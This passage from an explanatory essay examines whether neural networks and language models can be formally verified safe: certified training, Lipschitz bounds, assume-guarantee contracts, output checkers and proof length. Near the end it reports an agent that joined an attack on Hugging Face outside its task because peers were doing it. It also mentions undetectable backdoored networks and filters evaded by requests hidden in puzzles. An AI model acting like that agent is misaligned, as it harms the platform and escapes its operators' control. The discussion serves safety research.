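The second network's training used interval bound propagation, the layer-by-layer calculation of ranges that Agarwal's verifier also used. Suppose a unit has bias b and its inputs lie between known lower and upper limits. The unit's own lower limit is then

b + (positive weights × lower limits of their inputs) + (negative weights × upper limits of their inputs).

Swapping "lower" and "upper" gives its upper limit. If the unit is a ReLU, any negative limit becomes zero.

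Take a network with two inputs, p and q, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(p + q), h₂ = ReLU(p − q), y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5.

The model answers "yes" if the score y is positive and "no" otherwise. At p = 0.7 and q = 0.4 the score is 1.1 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the answer is "yes". The specification is that the answer stays "yes" when each input changes by up to 0.1.

1. The inputs: p lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and q between 0.3 and 0.5.
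2. The hidden units: h₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.3, and h₂ between 0.1 and 0.5.
3. The score: y is at least 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.1 and at most 1.3 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.7.

The lower limit is negative, so the method can't certify the network. But the specification is true, because p is larger than q throughout this region and so y = 2q − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. The intervals are too wide because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent.

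### Training on the bound

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to raise the score of 0.3, whereas certified training adjusts them to raise the lower limit of −0.1. The usual training algorithms still work because the limits are computed with the same kinds of operations as the score.

Changing the output weight of h₂ from −1 to −0.5, for example, raises the lower limit to 0.9 − 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.15, and the proof succeeds. But the network now computes a different function. For p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, its score rises from −0.1 to 0.2, so its output changes from "no" to "yes". If "no" was correct, the change that made the proof succeed also introduced an error.

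Another way is to change the network to y = 2 · ReLU(q) − 0.5. This gives the same answer as the original wherever p is larger than q, so it loses no accuracy on those inputs, and its interval for our region is exact, from 0.1 to 0.5. How much accuracy certified training loses therefore depends partly on whether it finds weights like these.

Sven Gowal and colleagues introduced training on interval bounds in 2018. Newer methods combine the interval bound, which overestimates how badly the network can do, with the result of an actual attack, which underestimates it. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

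α · (loss at the interval bound) + (1 − α) · (loss under attack),

where α sets the balance between the two. This mixture is not a guaranteed bound on anything, but that doesn't make the final proofs unsound, because a separate verifier checks the finished network. Melis and colleagues replaced the attack term with one that trains the network to give the same outputs on attacked images as their first network gives on clean ones.

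Some bounds are tighter than interval bounds, but training on them usually gives worse results. Melis and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes this to tighter bounds making the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise.

### Fewer undecided units

A branch-and-bound verifier has to split cases on unstable units. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained networks to have fewer of them. For each unit with lower limit l and upper limit u, they added a penalty of

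−tanh(1 + l · u),

where tanh is a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1. If l and u have opposite signs, the unit is undecided and l · u is negative. Limits of −2 and 2, for example, give a penalty close to 1, while limits of 1 and 3 give one close to −1.

Xiao and colleagues made their first gains with a simpler measure, training the network to have many weights equal to zero. Before this change, an exact verifier with an hour per image could prove robustness for only 19% of the images of handwritten digits it tried. Afterward, it succeeded on 89% with two minutes per image. The penalty on undecided units made verification a further 4 to 13 times faster.

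Researchers still develop such penalties. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) uses one based on the slope of the line that bounds an undecided unit from above. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) applies penalties to small networks that replace complicated functions in optimisation problems. Finding the exact optimum of such a network is much like verifying it, and the penalties made finding the optimum up to 10,000 times faster while accuracy stayed competitive.

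Not every unit can be made stable over a large region if the network has to do something complicated there, because a network whose units are all stable over a region is a linear function on that region. Being linear does little harm when the region is one photograph with its slight variations, since the network can be a different linear function around the next photograph. But if the region contains every prompt a chatbot might receive, a network with no undecided units would be a single linear function of its input, which is far too simple to hold a conversation.

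### Architectures with easy questions

Some architectures make particular questions easy whatever weights training produces. One family limits the network's Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If L is known for a classifier's scores, and we measure changes by ordinary Euclidean distance, then the label can't change as long as the input moves by less than

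(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that this check takes little computation, because a single run of the network already gives the scores. With scores of 3.0 and 1.6 and L = 1, no change to the input shorter than 0.99 can alter the label.

Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid L, but for an ordinary network it is usually far too large. Ten layers with a constant of 3 each give L = 59,049, which shrinks the safe distance in the example to about 0.00002. The true constant is hard to calculate. Froese and colleagues show that even approximating it within any fixed factor is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. Designers therefore build each layer to have a constant of 1, often with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it.

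This makes it easy to prove that an answer is stable near a given input. Brau and colleagues point out that stability does not prove the answer correct, because a network that is confidently wrong about an image is also wrong about every image nearby. Questions about all inputs at once also remain hard. Dividing the weights and biases in Soltanalian's networks by suitable constants gives each layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and changes the output only by rescaling it, so deciding whether the output ever exceeds a limit rescaled to match is still as hard as 3-SAT.

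In an input-convex network, no weight after the first layer is negative. The function it computes is therefore convex, or bowl-shaped. Its minimum is easy to find, so one linear program can determine whether the output ever falls below a limit. Determining whether the output ever rises above a limit is hard, because the maximum over a box of inputs is at one of the corners, and a box with d inputs has 2^d corners. For example, a small input-convex network can add up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all connected pairs of nodes in a graph. Its maximum for inputs between 0 and 1 is the largest number of connections that can run between two groups when the nodes are divided in two. Finding that number is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard. A developer who knows which limit matters can define the output so that the easy check covers it.

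Input-convexity also makes the Lipschitz constant easier to calculate, but only for some ways of measuring distance. Froese and colleagues prove that the calculation takes polynomial time if the size of a change is the sum of the changes to the individual inputs. If the size is the largest single change, the calculation takes 2^d · poly(N) time, where N is the length of the network's description. With Euclidean distance, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

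A two-level lattice network takes the smallest value in each of several groups of linear functions and outputs the largest of these. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* shows that verifying such a network takes polynomial time for any fixed number of inputs. The proof draws a boundary wherever two of the linear functions are equal. Within each region between the boundaries, the order of the functions never changes, so the network always outputs the same function and linear programming can verify that region. Twenty functions have 190 such boundaries, which create at most 18,146 regions when there are two inputs but can create about 10¹⁶ when there are ten.

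One kind of specification is tractable to check regardless of the number of inputs. The output exceeds a limit only if every function in some group exceeds it, and checking this takes one linear program per group. But the output falls below a limit only if every group contains a function below it. The groups then behave like the clauses of a 3-SAT formula, and checking whether the output can fall below the limit is NP-hard.

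Lattice networks can represent anything that a ReLU network can, but they may have to be enormous. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* cites deep networks whose number of different linear pieces grows exponentially with their size, and a lattice network has to list each piece separately.

### The price in accuracy

The table shows results for the seven-layer architecture that most research on certified training uses. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier also proves that no permitted change to the image alters that label. Tiny ImageNet is a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

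| Dataset and largest change per colour value | Trained only against attacks: standard | Interval bounds alone: standard / certified | A leading newer method: standard / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps of 255 | 88.7% | 69.2% / 56.0% | 79.2% / 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps of 255 | 73.6% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 53.7% / 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1 step of 255 | 46.8% | 32.1% / 21.6% | 39.8% / 30.7% |

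The first column and the newer CIFAR-10 results come from Melis and colleagues. The others come from Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, who retuned the main methods under equal conditions in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). For comparison, the best ordinary classifiers have exceeded 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for years.

For small changes to the input, certified accuracy on the first benchmark has risen from the 46% that Xiao and colleagues achieved in 2018 to 65% now. For larger changes, Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress since the first interval-bound method has been marginal. They also found that reported scores are too high, because researchers commonly tune their methods on the same images they use for the final test. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the results got worse.

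Giving the verifier more computing time would not recover much of the loss. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit per CIFAR-10 image from 1,000 seconds to 100 and got the same trade-off curves between standard and certified accuracy.

It is less clear whether this drawback is smaller for larger models. Most Lipschitz-bounded networks have had at most 32 million parameters, and making them bigger soon stopped helping. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a way to keep weight matrices orthogonal during training with less computation, and built networks with one to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, these networks had certified accuracy up to 8 percentage points higher than earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks, and the gains did not level off as the networks grew.

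These proofs still cover only tiny changes to the input. The 8-point gain is for changes with a Euclidean length of 1. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 colour values. If each is scaled to between 0 and 1, a change of that length spread evenly across them moves each value by less than one step on a 255-step scale.

### Language models

Lipschitz bounds are hard to apply to transformers because attention has no simple one. Hu and colleagues replaced attention with a step that moves part of the information at each position in the image to neighbouring positions. This was enough for classifying images, but nobody seems to have built a capable language model this way.

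Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, come closer to language models. They studied small networks that read a text one token at a time and keep a memory of fixed size, as some alternatives to transformers do. In the simplest case, each number h in the memory changes according to

new h = a · h + u,

where a is between 0 and 1 and u depends on the latest tokens. If a = 0.9 and an attacker can shift each u by up to 0.01, the total shift in h never exceeds 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however long the text is. A verifier can therefore cover texts of any length without reading them to the end.

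Small design choices can make a model hard to verify. In an example from Xie and Alanwar, the model's memory is a pair of numbers that each step rotates and shrinks. If an attacker can shift each input by ε, the memory never moves further than about 4.7ε. But a verifier that keeps a separate interval for each number encloses the possible values in an upright square. Each rotation tilts that square, and only a larger upright square can contain it, so the intervals grow by about 20% per token and extend to roughly 23,000ε after 50 tokens. Tracking the pair with a disk instead of a square keeps the bound at 4.7ε.

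The results with trained networks were mixed. In one task, the attacker could put any number of slightly altered copies of a passage in front of a document the network had to classify. One type of network kept over 80% accuracy, and the share of its classifications that could be certified was only a few points lower than with the document alone. Mamba, a better-known design, fell below 78% accuracy in two of three training runs. Certificates covering every possible text made from a given set of tokens were informative mainly when the set contained a single token, but a chatbot's specification would have to cover texts made from its whole vocabulary.

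### Turning a network into code

Tegmark and Omohundro want to replace the trained network with code that carries a proof. Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama did something similar on a small scale in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). They trained a neural network to play a toy version of Pong, used the network to train a decision tree (a set of nested if-then rules), and proved that the tree never loses.

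The proof is about the tree, so the difficulty of verifying the network doesn't matter. But the tree has to play well enough to replace the network. This is feasible in a game whose state is a few numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball. Nobody knows how to write such a program that can do what a language model does, and a much weaker program with a proof would have the same drawback as an inaccurate verifiable network.

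### Can a verifiable model compete?

A developer who gives up ten or twenty points of accuracy for a proof will probably lose customers to one who doesn't. A law requiring proofs would remove this disadvantage among the developers it covered, but their models would still be less useful. The objection is stronger for frontier models, because no one has shown that broad good behaviour can be proved even if developers accept a large loss of accuracy.

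The accuracy figures, however, are for stability around as many inputs as possible, which is a demanding property. Guaranteeing other properties reduces accuracy much less. For example, the extra unit that caps a network's output changes only outputs that would have exceeded the limit.

Supporters of verification also reply that only the components that safety depends on need a proof. A large unverified model could plan a robot's movements while a small verified program blocks any movement that is too fast or too close to a person. The small program doesn't need a frontier model's capabilities, because its job is much simpler. This approach works less well for a component that must recognise dangerous help in any language, in computer code or in a cipher. To do that reliably, the component would have to understand text about as well as the model it supervises, which would make it just as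 hard to make verifiable.

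## Can one hard claim be split into smaller ones that are easy to check?

Developers can use a small program to block a robot's unsafe movements, then verify that program, which is easier than proving a claim about a large model. They can also prove a claim for only some inputs, or split the system into components and prove something about each. Another option is to check every output as it appears, so that only the checker needs a proof.

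### Claims about fewer inputs

Most of the proofs about image classifiers cover one image and its slight variations. Researchers call this property local robustness. For an image x and a small number ε, it requires that

label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ whose colour values each differ from those of x by at most ε.

This restriction doesn't make verification easier in the worst case. The inputs to Soltanalian's networks range from 0 to 1. If the first layer stretches the tiny box around x to fill that range, deciding whether the label changes inside the box is as hard as 3-SAT. The restriction does help with trained networks, because slight changes to an image leave most of the network's units stable.

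If a network has few inputs, proofs about small regions of its input space can be combined into a proof about the whole space. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so cutting the range of each into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, which a verifier can check one at a time. A small photograph has 3,072 colour values, so even cutting each range in half gives 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, boxes, which is too many to check this way.

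The same problem arises with prompts. Suppose someone proved that a chatbot refuses one prompt of 1,000 tokens, and still refuses when any number of those tokens are each replaced with one of four near-synonyms. The proof would cover 5¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁹⁹, prompts. With the vocabulary assumed earlier, that is about one in 10⁴³⁰¹ of all prompts of that length, and an attacker could write one the proof doesn't cover.

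A system can also look for a local proof each time it receives an input, and decline to answer if it finds none. This is practical for Lipschitz-bounded networks. But the proof only shows that the system would respond the same way to slightly different inputs, so a chatbot could pass this check while giving dangerous help.

### Contracts between components

If we split the system into parts, the claim still covers every input. Suppose the software of an electric heater has two modules. The first reads 20 bits of sensor data and calculates a base power of *a* watts. The second reads 20 bits from other sensors, calculates an extra *b* watts, and sends *a* + *b* to the heater. The total must never exceed 100 watts. Together the modules read 40 bits, so testing every combination takes 2⁴⁰ runs, or about 1.1 trillion.

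A contract at the interface could state that a never exceeds 60. Checking this for the first module takes 2²⁰ runs. The second module may then assume that a is at most 60 and must guarantee that a + b is at most 100. For any sensor data, a + b is highest when a = 60, so another 2²⁰ runs with that value are enough. The two checks together take about 2.1 million runs. Ten such modules in a row would take 2²⁰⁰ runs to check as a whole system, but about 10 million to check separately.

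The contract has to be both true and strong enough. Say the first module's output, a, goes up to 55, and the second module adds at most 38. Any limit on a from 55 to 62 then works. A limit of 50 is false because a can exceed it, and a limit of 70 is true but too weak because 70 + 38 is more than 100.

Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning, and *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) sets out its standard definitions. A contract is a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee, each a set of possible behaviours. A component meets the contract if all its behaviours in A are also in G. The contract doesn't restrict behaviours outside A. If every component meets its own contract, then every statement "if A, then G" holds. A requirement for the whole system is then proved if these statements together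 imply it.

Learned components will sometimes break their contracts, so *ScenicProver* (2025) also defines the probability that a component satisfies its contract. If each of ten components breaks its contract in at most one run in 1,000, all ten contracts hold in at least 99% of runs.

### How engineers verify division

Chip makers have reason to use proofs like these because errors can be expensive and testing every input can take too long. In the mid-1990s, Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to some divisions, which cost the company $475 million, according to *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking*. Simulating an operation on every pair of 16-bit numbers takes 150 days of processor time. At the same speed, simulating it on every pair of 32-bit numbers would take about 1.8 billion years.

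Dasari and Ciesielski, in *Formal Verification of Restoring Dividers made Fast and Simple*, verify circuits that divide whole numbers. The circuit does long division in binary. Each layer subtracts a shifted copy of the divisor D if it fits, and passes on what is left. With three layers, it divides 23 by 6 like this:

1. The first layer tries to subtract 24, which doesn't fit. It outputs the quotient bit 0 and passes on 23.
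2. The second layer subtracts 12, outputs 1 and passes on 11.
3. The third layer subtracts 6, outputs 1 and leaves a remainder of 5.

The bits 011 are the number 3 in binary, and 3 × 6 + 5 = 23. The contract for the layer that tries to subtract 2^(i−1) · D is:

if the incoming number is less than 2^i · D, the outgoing number is less than 2^(i−1) · D.

This holds whether or not the layer subtracts. If it does, the result is less than 2^i · D − 2^(i−1) · D = 2^(i−1) · D. If it doesn't, the incoming number was already below that limit. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption, and the last guarantee is that the remainder R is less than D. Adding up all the subtractions gives X = Q · D + R for a dividend X and a quotient Q. Together, these two facts define division, and the argument works for any number of layers.

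A computer still has to check that the gates in each layer behave as the argument requires. Dasari and Ciesielski treat the decision to subtract as a separate signal and fix its value. When the signal is off, the path through the layer must reduce to bare wires, and when it is on, the layer must match a reference subtractor. Another small check confirms that the layer sets this signal correctly. A circuit for 1,023-bit dividends has 512 layers. A few small checks per layer replace a search through up to 2⁵¹² combinations of decisions, and the whole proof took 9.4 minutes.

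Processors mostly divide floating-point numbers, which consist of a string of digits (the significand) and an exponent. The circuits that do this also have to handle exponents and rounding. Engineers reported in 2023 that a divide-and-conquer proof for double-precision (64-bit) division took seven and a half hours of computing.

Even floating-point addition is hard to verify, because the circuit must shift one number to line it up with the other, and the size of the shift depends on the exponents. SemiWiki, a trade site for the chip industry, describes a proof that treats each shift size as a separate case, then splits those cases by the number of leading zeros in the result. The effort then grows polynomially instead of exponentially with the size of the circuit. Proofs that had timed out after two hours now finish in 10 to 300 seconds.

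KiranKumar, Puri and colleagues, in *Novel Paradigm in Formally Verifying Complex Algorithms*, applied assume-guarantee reasoning to an Intel circuit that multiplies matrices for machine learning. Each of its eight stages multiplies several pairs of numbers and adds the products to a running total. The engineers proved that each multiplier in a stage was correct, used those results to prove the stage's output correct, and then verified the next stage assuming the previous one was right. This exposed two bugs that simulation had missed, one of which appeared only when the running total was zero and both products were extremely small. Such a proof shows that the chip does a neural network's arithmetic correctly, but not that the network's outputs are safe.

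### Finding the contract

The contracts for a divider are easy to find because its designers built each layer to carry out one step of long division. Even on chips, the right contract is often less obvious. *Achieving End-to-End Formal Verification*, a set of slides from Intel on large floating-point circuits, notes that optimised circuits rarely have internal points whose values equal those in the reference model, so the engineers had to look for looser relations, such as a product in the circuit equalling the reference product shifted by some number of places. In *Formal that "Floats" High* (2025), engineers split an adder into stages and used their tool's counterexamples to refine the proof until it succeeded.

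The layers of a neural network seem like natural places for contracts, and interval bound propagation in effect produces one for each layer. In the earlier example with inputs p and q, the hidden layer's contract was that h₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.3 and h₂ between 0.1 and 0.5, which is true but too weak to prove the specification. The contract "h₁ − h₂ is at least 0.6" is also true and is strong enough, because the score is h₁ − h₂ − 0.5. But finding it requires noticing that p cancels out.

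Each layer of a language model passes on hundreds or thousands of numbers per token, and no designer chose what they represent. Someone looking for a contract would first have to discover which relations among these numbers hold for every prompt and matter for safety.

If a system is safe, a suitable contract always exists, because the contract can list everything the first component can output. But that list may be extremely long, and there isn't always a shorter contract that works. A short contract with short proofs for both components would be a short certificate that the whole system is safe. If NP and coNP differ, some safe networks have no such certificate.

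Programs can search for some of the facts that such proofs need. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) describes a method for doing this in systems whose components must keep their guarantees at every time step. The proofs can depend heavily on their assumptions. In one of the paper's examples, a component of a toy transaction system provably keeps the data consistent if no component ever aborts a transaction, but in a real system some components will.

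Researchers who verify machines that contain a neural network usually write one contract for the whole network. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) starts from a safety requirement for the machine and derives a specification for the network strong enough to imply it. A language called Vehicle then translates the specification into a training objective, queries for a network verifier, and code for a program that checks the proof about the rest of the machine. The paper identifies only one earlier attempt to verify such a system in this way.

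This is feasible when the network's output is a steering angle or a speed. When components exchange sentences, they may interpret the same words differently. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are insufficient if the interfaces don't preserve the meanings the contracts depend on. For example, a vision model might guarantee that it reports "the road is clear" only when there are no vehicles within 50 metres, while the planning module assumes that the phrase also rules out pedestrians. The car could then hit a pedestrian even though each component met its own contract.

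### Checking outputs instead of models

The design by Melo and colleagues, in which a program checks each output y against the specification S, spares the developer from proving anything about the model. If S is hard to evaluate, the model can also supply a proof that y satisfies it, and the program, called the checker, passes y on only if the proof is valid. The developer then has to prove one theorem, for every x and y:

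if the checker accepts y for the input x, then S(x, y) is true.

The model f does not appear in this theorem, so its size has no effect on how hard the theorem is to prove. A backdoor or a 3-SAT formula inside the model also makes no difference, because a bad output can't pass the checker. But the developer loses any guarantee that the model will be useful, since it may fail to produce outputs that the checker accepts.

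*FloatLib* (2026), a library for floating-point arithmetic with proofs in Lean, contains a divider that works this way. A fast routine proposes a quotient q and a remainder r for the significands n and d. The library accepts them only if

q · d + r = n · 2^s and r < d,

where s is the number of places by which the library shifts n. Only one pair of whole numbers satisfies both conditions. Take n = 13, d = 11 and s = 3, which are much smaller than the numbers the library handles. The left side must then equal 104. The proposal q = 9 and r = 5 passes. The proposal q = 8 and r = 16 also gives 104, but it fails the second condition. If a proposal fails, a slower routine with its own correctness proof does the division.

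The check takes one multiplication, one addition and two comparisons, and nobody has to verify the fast routine. In FloatLib that routine is a textbook algorithm, but a language model could propose q and r instead and the answers would be just as trustworthy. The AI-written refutations of ETH, with their Lean proofs, relied on the same division of labour. (How far AI systems can write such proofs for large programs is a question in itself.)

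The result now depends on the checker, which can have faults of its own. One of the Intel circuits that KiranKumar and colleagues describe includes a block that checks arithmetic results by comparing residues, the remainders after division by a fixed number. If that number is 3 and the circuit multiplies 14 by 17, both factors leave a remainder of 2. Since 2 × 2 = 4 leaves a remainder of 1, the product must also leave 1, as the correct answer, 238, does. The block would report an error for 239, which leaves 2. But it would accept 241, which is also wrong but leaves 1, so this checker is not sound.

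The block also contained several bugs. To find them, the engineers first proved the arithmetic unit correct and then tried to prove, for each of about 50 operations, that the block never reported an error. This method finds false alarms, but it can't show that the block catches real errors, because a block that never reported anything would pass.

Output checking is harder when S is a judgement about harm. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 paper by Sarah Ball, Shafi Goldwasser and others, who construct language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also identify settings in which filtering the outputs is intractable. A filter can fail because it has less computing time than the model. If a user hides a request in a puzzle that takes an hour of computing to solve, a model with an hour can read the request,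 but a filter with one second can't. A checker that requires a proof can reject anything without one, but someone must first define harmlessness precisely enough for a model to prove it.

Some harms also don't show up in any single output. For example, an agent limited to €1,000 per payment could still empty an account with 500 payments, unless the checker also keeps a running total. Cumulative information is harder to track than payments. The same paper cites research by Glukhov and colleagues (2025) showing that individually safe answers can reveal harmful information when combined.

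Honesty is especially hard to split into claims that are easy to check. A report on a drug trial can mislead by leaving out one serious side effect, even if every sentence in it is true. A chatbot can tell two users opposite things, each plausible on its own. A lie also differs from a mistake in what the speaker believes, so a checker that has only the text can't distinguish them. A developer could usefully prove that every quotation in a report matches its source, but many such proofs together would not establish that the report is honest.

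### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Gerrit Großmann argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that "Alignment does not compose." Even if each AI system behaves well by itself, a group of them may not. Someone would therefore have to establish safety again for the group and for the society it operates in.

Großmann cites several experiments from 2026. Shen and colleagues compared single agents with organisations of several agents, all built from models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's model Claude. The organisations were better at achieving business goals but did worse on ethical criteria. De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default opinion, and found that conformity could push a whole population towards the opposite opinion. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal, but the agents sometimes pursued conflicting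 goals when they could exchange private messages. Großmann acknowledges that none of these studies shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand.

The best reply is that contracts do compose. If every component meets its contract and the system still causes harm, then either the contracts were too weak to rule out that harm or one of their assumptions was false. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each may send a public agency at most ten comments a day. If the agency can read only 5,000 a day, the agents can overwhelm it with 10,000 while each keeps to its contract. The remedy is to derive the contracts from the requirement for the whole system, which here is at most 5,000 comments a day. Each agent could be limited to five, or a small program could count the comments from all of them against that total.

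In the opinion experiment, the contract's assumption is false. An agent that follows its default opinion when alone satisfies a contract that assumes it is alone, but that contract guarantees nothing when other agents are present. Großmann also quotes an agent that took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent noted that the attack was outside its intended task, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it." A contract that held among other agents would have to cover every message they might send, so it would again be a universal property of the model, and hard to prove.

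Großmann's argument is stronger where nobody controls all the components. People, institutions and other developers' agents have not agreed to any contract, and they change their behaviour in response to the system. One of his examples is software that sends more police to areas with more recorded crime. The extra police record more crime there, so the software sends still more police. The software and the police may both be following their instructions exactly. Engineers do verify feedback loops, but they need a mathematical model of the whole loop, and nobody has a reliable one for a city or an economy.

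Sometimes the check can go somewhere else. The company can limit only its own 1,000 agents, but the agency can limit how many comments it accepts without knowing who or what wrote them. This would keep its staff from being overwhelmed, though it may also turn away comments from real people.

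## Can AI systems find proofs that are out of reach today?

Supporters of provable safety expect AI systems to write the proofs that people can't. Nobody has yet proved a frontier model safe. If a short proof exists but is hard to find, an AI system that is better at searching could help find it, but it couldn't help if every proof is too long to write down.

A proof can be out of reach because it is hard to find or because it is too long to write down. Pierre de Fermat believed that 4,294,967,297 was prime. Leonhard Euler showed in 1732 that it equals 641 × 6,700,417. His proof fits on one line, but finding the 641 was hard. It is easy to think of a way to prove a chatbot safe, which is to check its 1,000-token prompts one at a time, but that proof would have at least 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ lines. If no proof is much shorter than that, no AI system will ever produce one, however capable it is.

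A short proof can still be hard to find. Resolution is a simple system for proving that logical formulas have no solution. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller showed in 2019 that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm can always find a resolution proof in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. Cryptography can also put robustness proofs out of reach. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoored networks that no efficient test can tell apart from honest ones, so no efficient method can prove those honest networks robust.

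But neither result concerns a single model, and AI systems now find proofs that people had failed to find for decades. Fortnow recalls on the blog Computational Complexity that in 2022 he thought AI was still far from filling in the details of his informal proofs. Less than five years later, AI models find the proofs themselves. He also repeats a joke from 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven open problems, that anyone who proved P = NP would earn seven million because they could use the result to solve the other six. Fortnow adds the condition that the formal proofs must not be too long.

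### How long the shortest proof can be

A proof system is a fixed set of rules for writing proofs, with a checker whose running time is polynomial in the length of the proof. In 1979 Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow pointed out that NP would equal coNP if some proof system had a polynomial-length proof for every formula that is false under all settings of its variables, because each proof would be a short certificate that its formula is never true. So if NP and coNP differ, every proof system, including any that people or AI invent later, lacks short proofs of some true statements.

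For some weak proof systems, researchers have found such statements without relying on unproven assumptions. One such system is resolution, which has a single rule: from (A or B) and (not A or C), conclude (B or C). A proof applies this rule until it produces an empty clause, which no setting can satisfy. SAT solvers that learn clauses in effect write resolution proofs.

The best-known hard case is the pigeonhole formula, which states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes without sharing. For 11 pigeons and 10 holes, it has 110 true-or-false variables, one for each combination of pigeon and hole, and 561 clauses. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of the shortest resolution proof that this is impossible grows exponentially with n.

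People see the contradiction by counting. If each of the 110 letters counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, the total must be at least 11, because every pigeon has a hole, and at most 10, because no hole has two pigeons. A proof system whose lines are inequalities between whole numbers can express this argument in a number of steps polynomial in n. Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that ordinary propositional logic can too. Resolution can't, because it has no compact way to express a count.

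### Can a true safety claim have no proof at all?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues for the stronger limit that some true safety claims have no proof of any length in a given formal system. Many different programs can print a given string x, and the length of the shortest one is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x). A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

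In Hasan's argument, x encodes one input, the model's output and a policy, and P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. The theorem is that, once n is large enough, a sound formal system T can't prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose T could prove such a statement for n = 1 billion. A program could then go through all of T's proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and print the x in it. The program would need only the rules of T, instructions for the search, and the number n, which takes 30 bits. If the whole program took 100,000 bits, K(x) would be at most 100,000, yet T would have proved that K(x) is over a billion.

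The theorem is correct, but the part that T can't prove is K(x) > n. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that formal systems can't prove this for large n, so they can't prove it combined with P(x) either. The theorem doesn't imply Hasan's conclusion that no verifier of this kind can certify every compliant x whose complexity exceeds some fixed bound. Suppose the policy is that the model must repeat its input exactly, and the input is a million coin tosses. The complexity of x is then about a million bits, but a proof of P(x) only has to compare two strings bit by bit. In general, if a program can evaluate the policy, the record of its run is a proof.

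Hasan proposes attaching a proof of compliance to each output. But Hasan defines verification as the existence of a proof in T, so if the conclusion were right, some outputs would have no proof to attach. A true claim about finitely many prompts always has a proof, though it may be very long.

### The proofs that network verifiers write

Network verifiers usually supply no proof when they report that a network is safe. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, modified the verifier Marabou to supply one. Their toy example has two inputs and two ReLU units in a row:

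h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−2 · h₁),

with x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The output is h₂, and the specification forbids outputs between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof is a tree of cases, each ending in a contradiction:

- If the first unit is off, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0. But it is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- If the first unit is on and the second is off, the output is 0, which is below 0.25.
- If both are on, the second unit's input is at least 0. But it equals −2 · (x₁ − x₂), which is at most −2.

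For most cases, the certificate is a list of multipliers. The checker multiplies each of the network's linear equations by its multiplier and adds the results, which gives an equation that no permitted values can satisfy. A version of Farkas's lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints contradict each other.

Isac and colleagues tried this on 180 questions about the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou found no bad input for 113 of them, and the proofs for those 113 had more than 1.46 million final cases. The checker rejected 77 of these cases, probably because of rounding errors, but a more precise solver confirmed all 77. Producing the proofs added only 5.7% to the running time on average.

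The length of such a proof depends on how many times the verifier splits a case, which can be exponential in the number of units, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out. To shorten the proofs, *PICID* (2025) uses the contradictions for clause learning, and *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) adds inequalities so that a proof need not go through the on/off patterns one by one.

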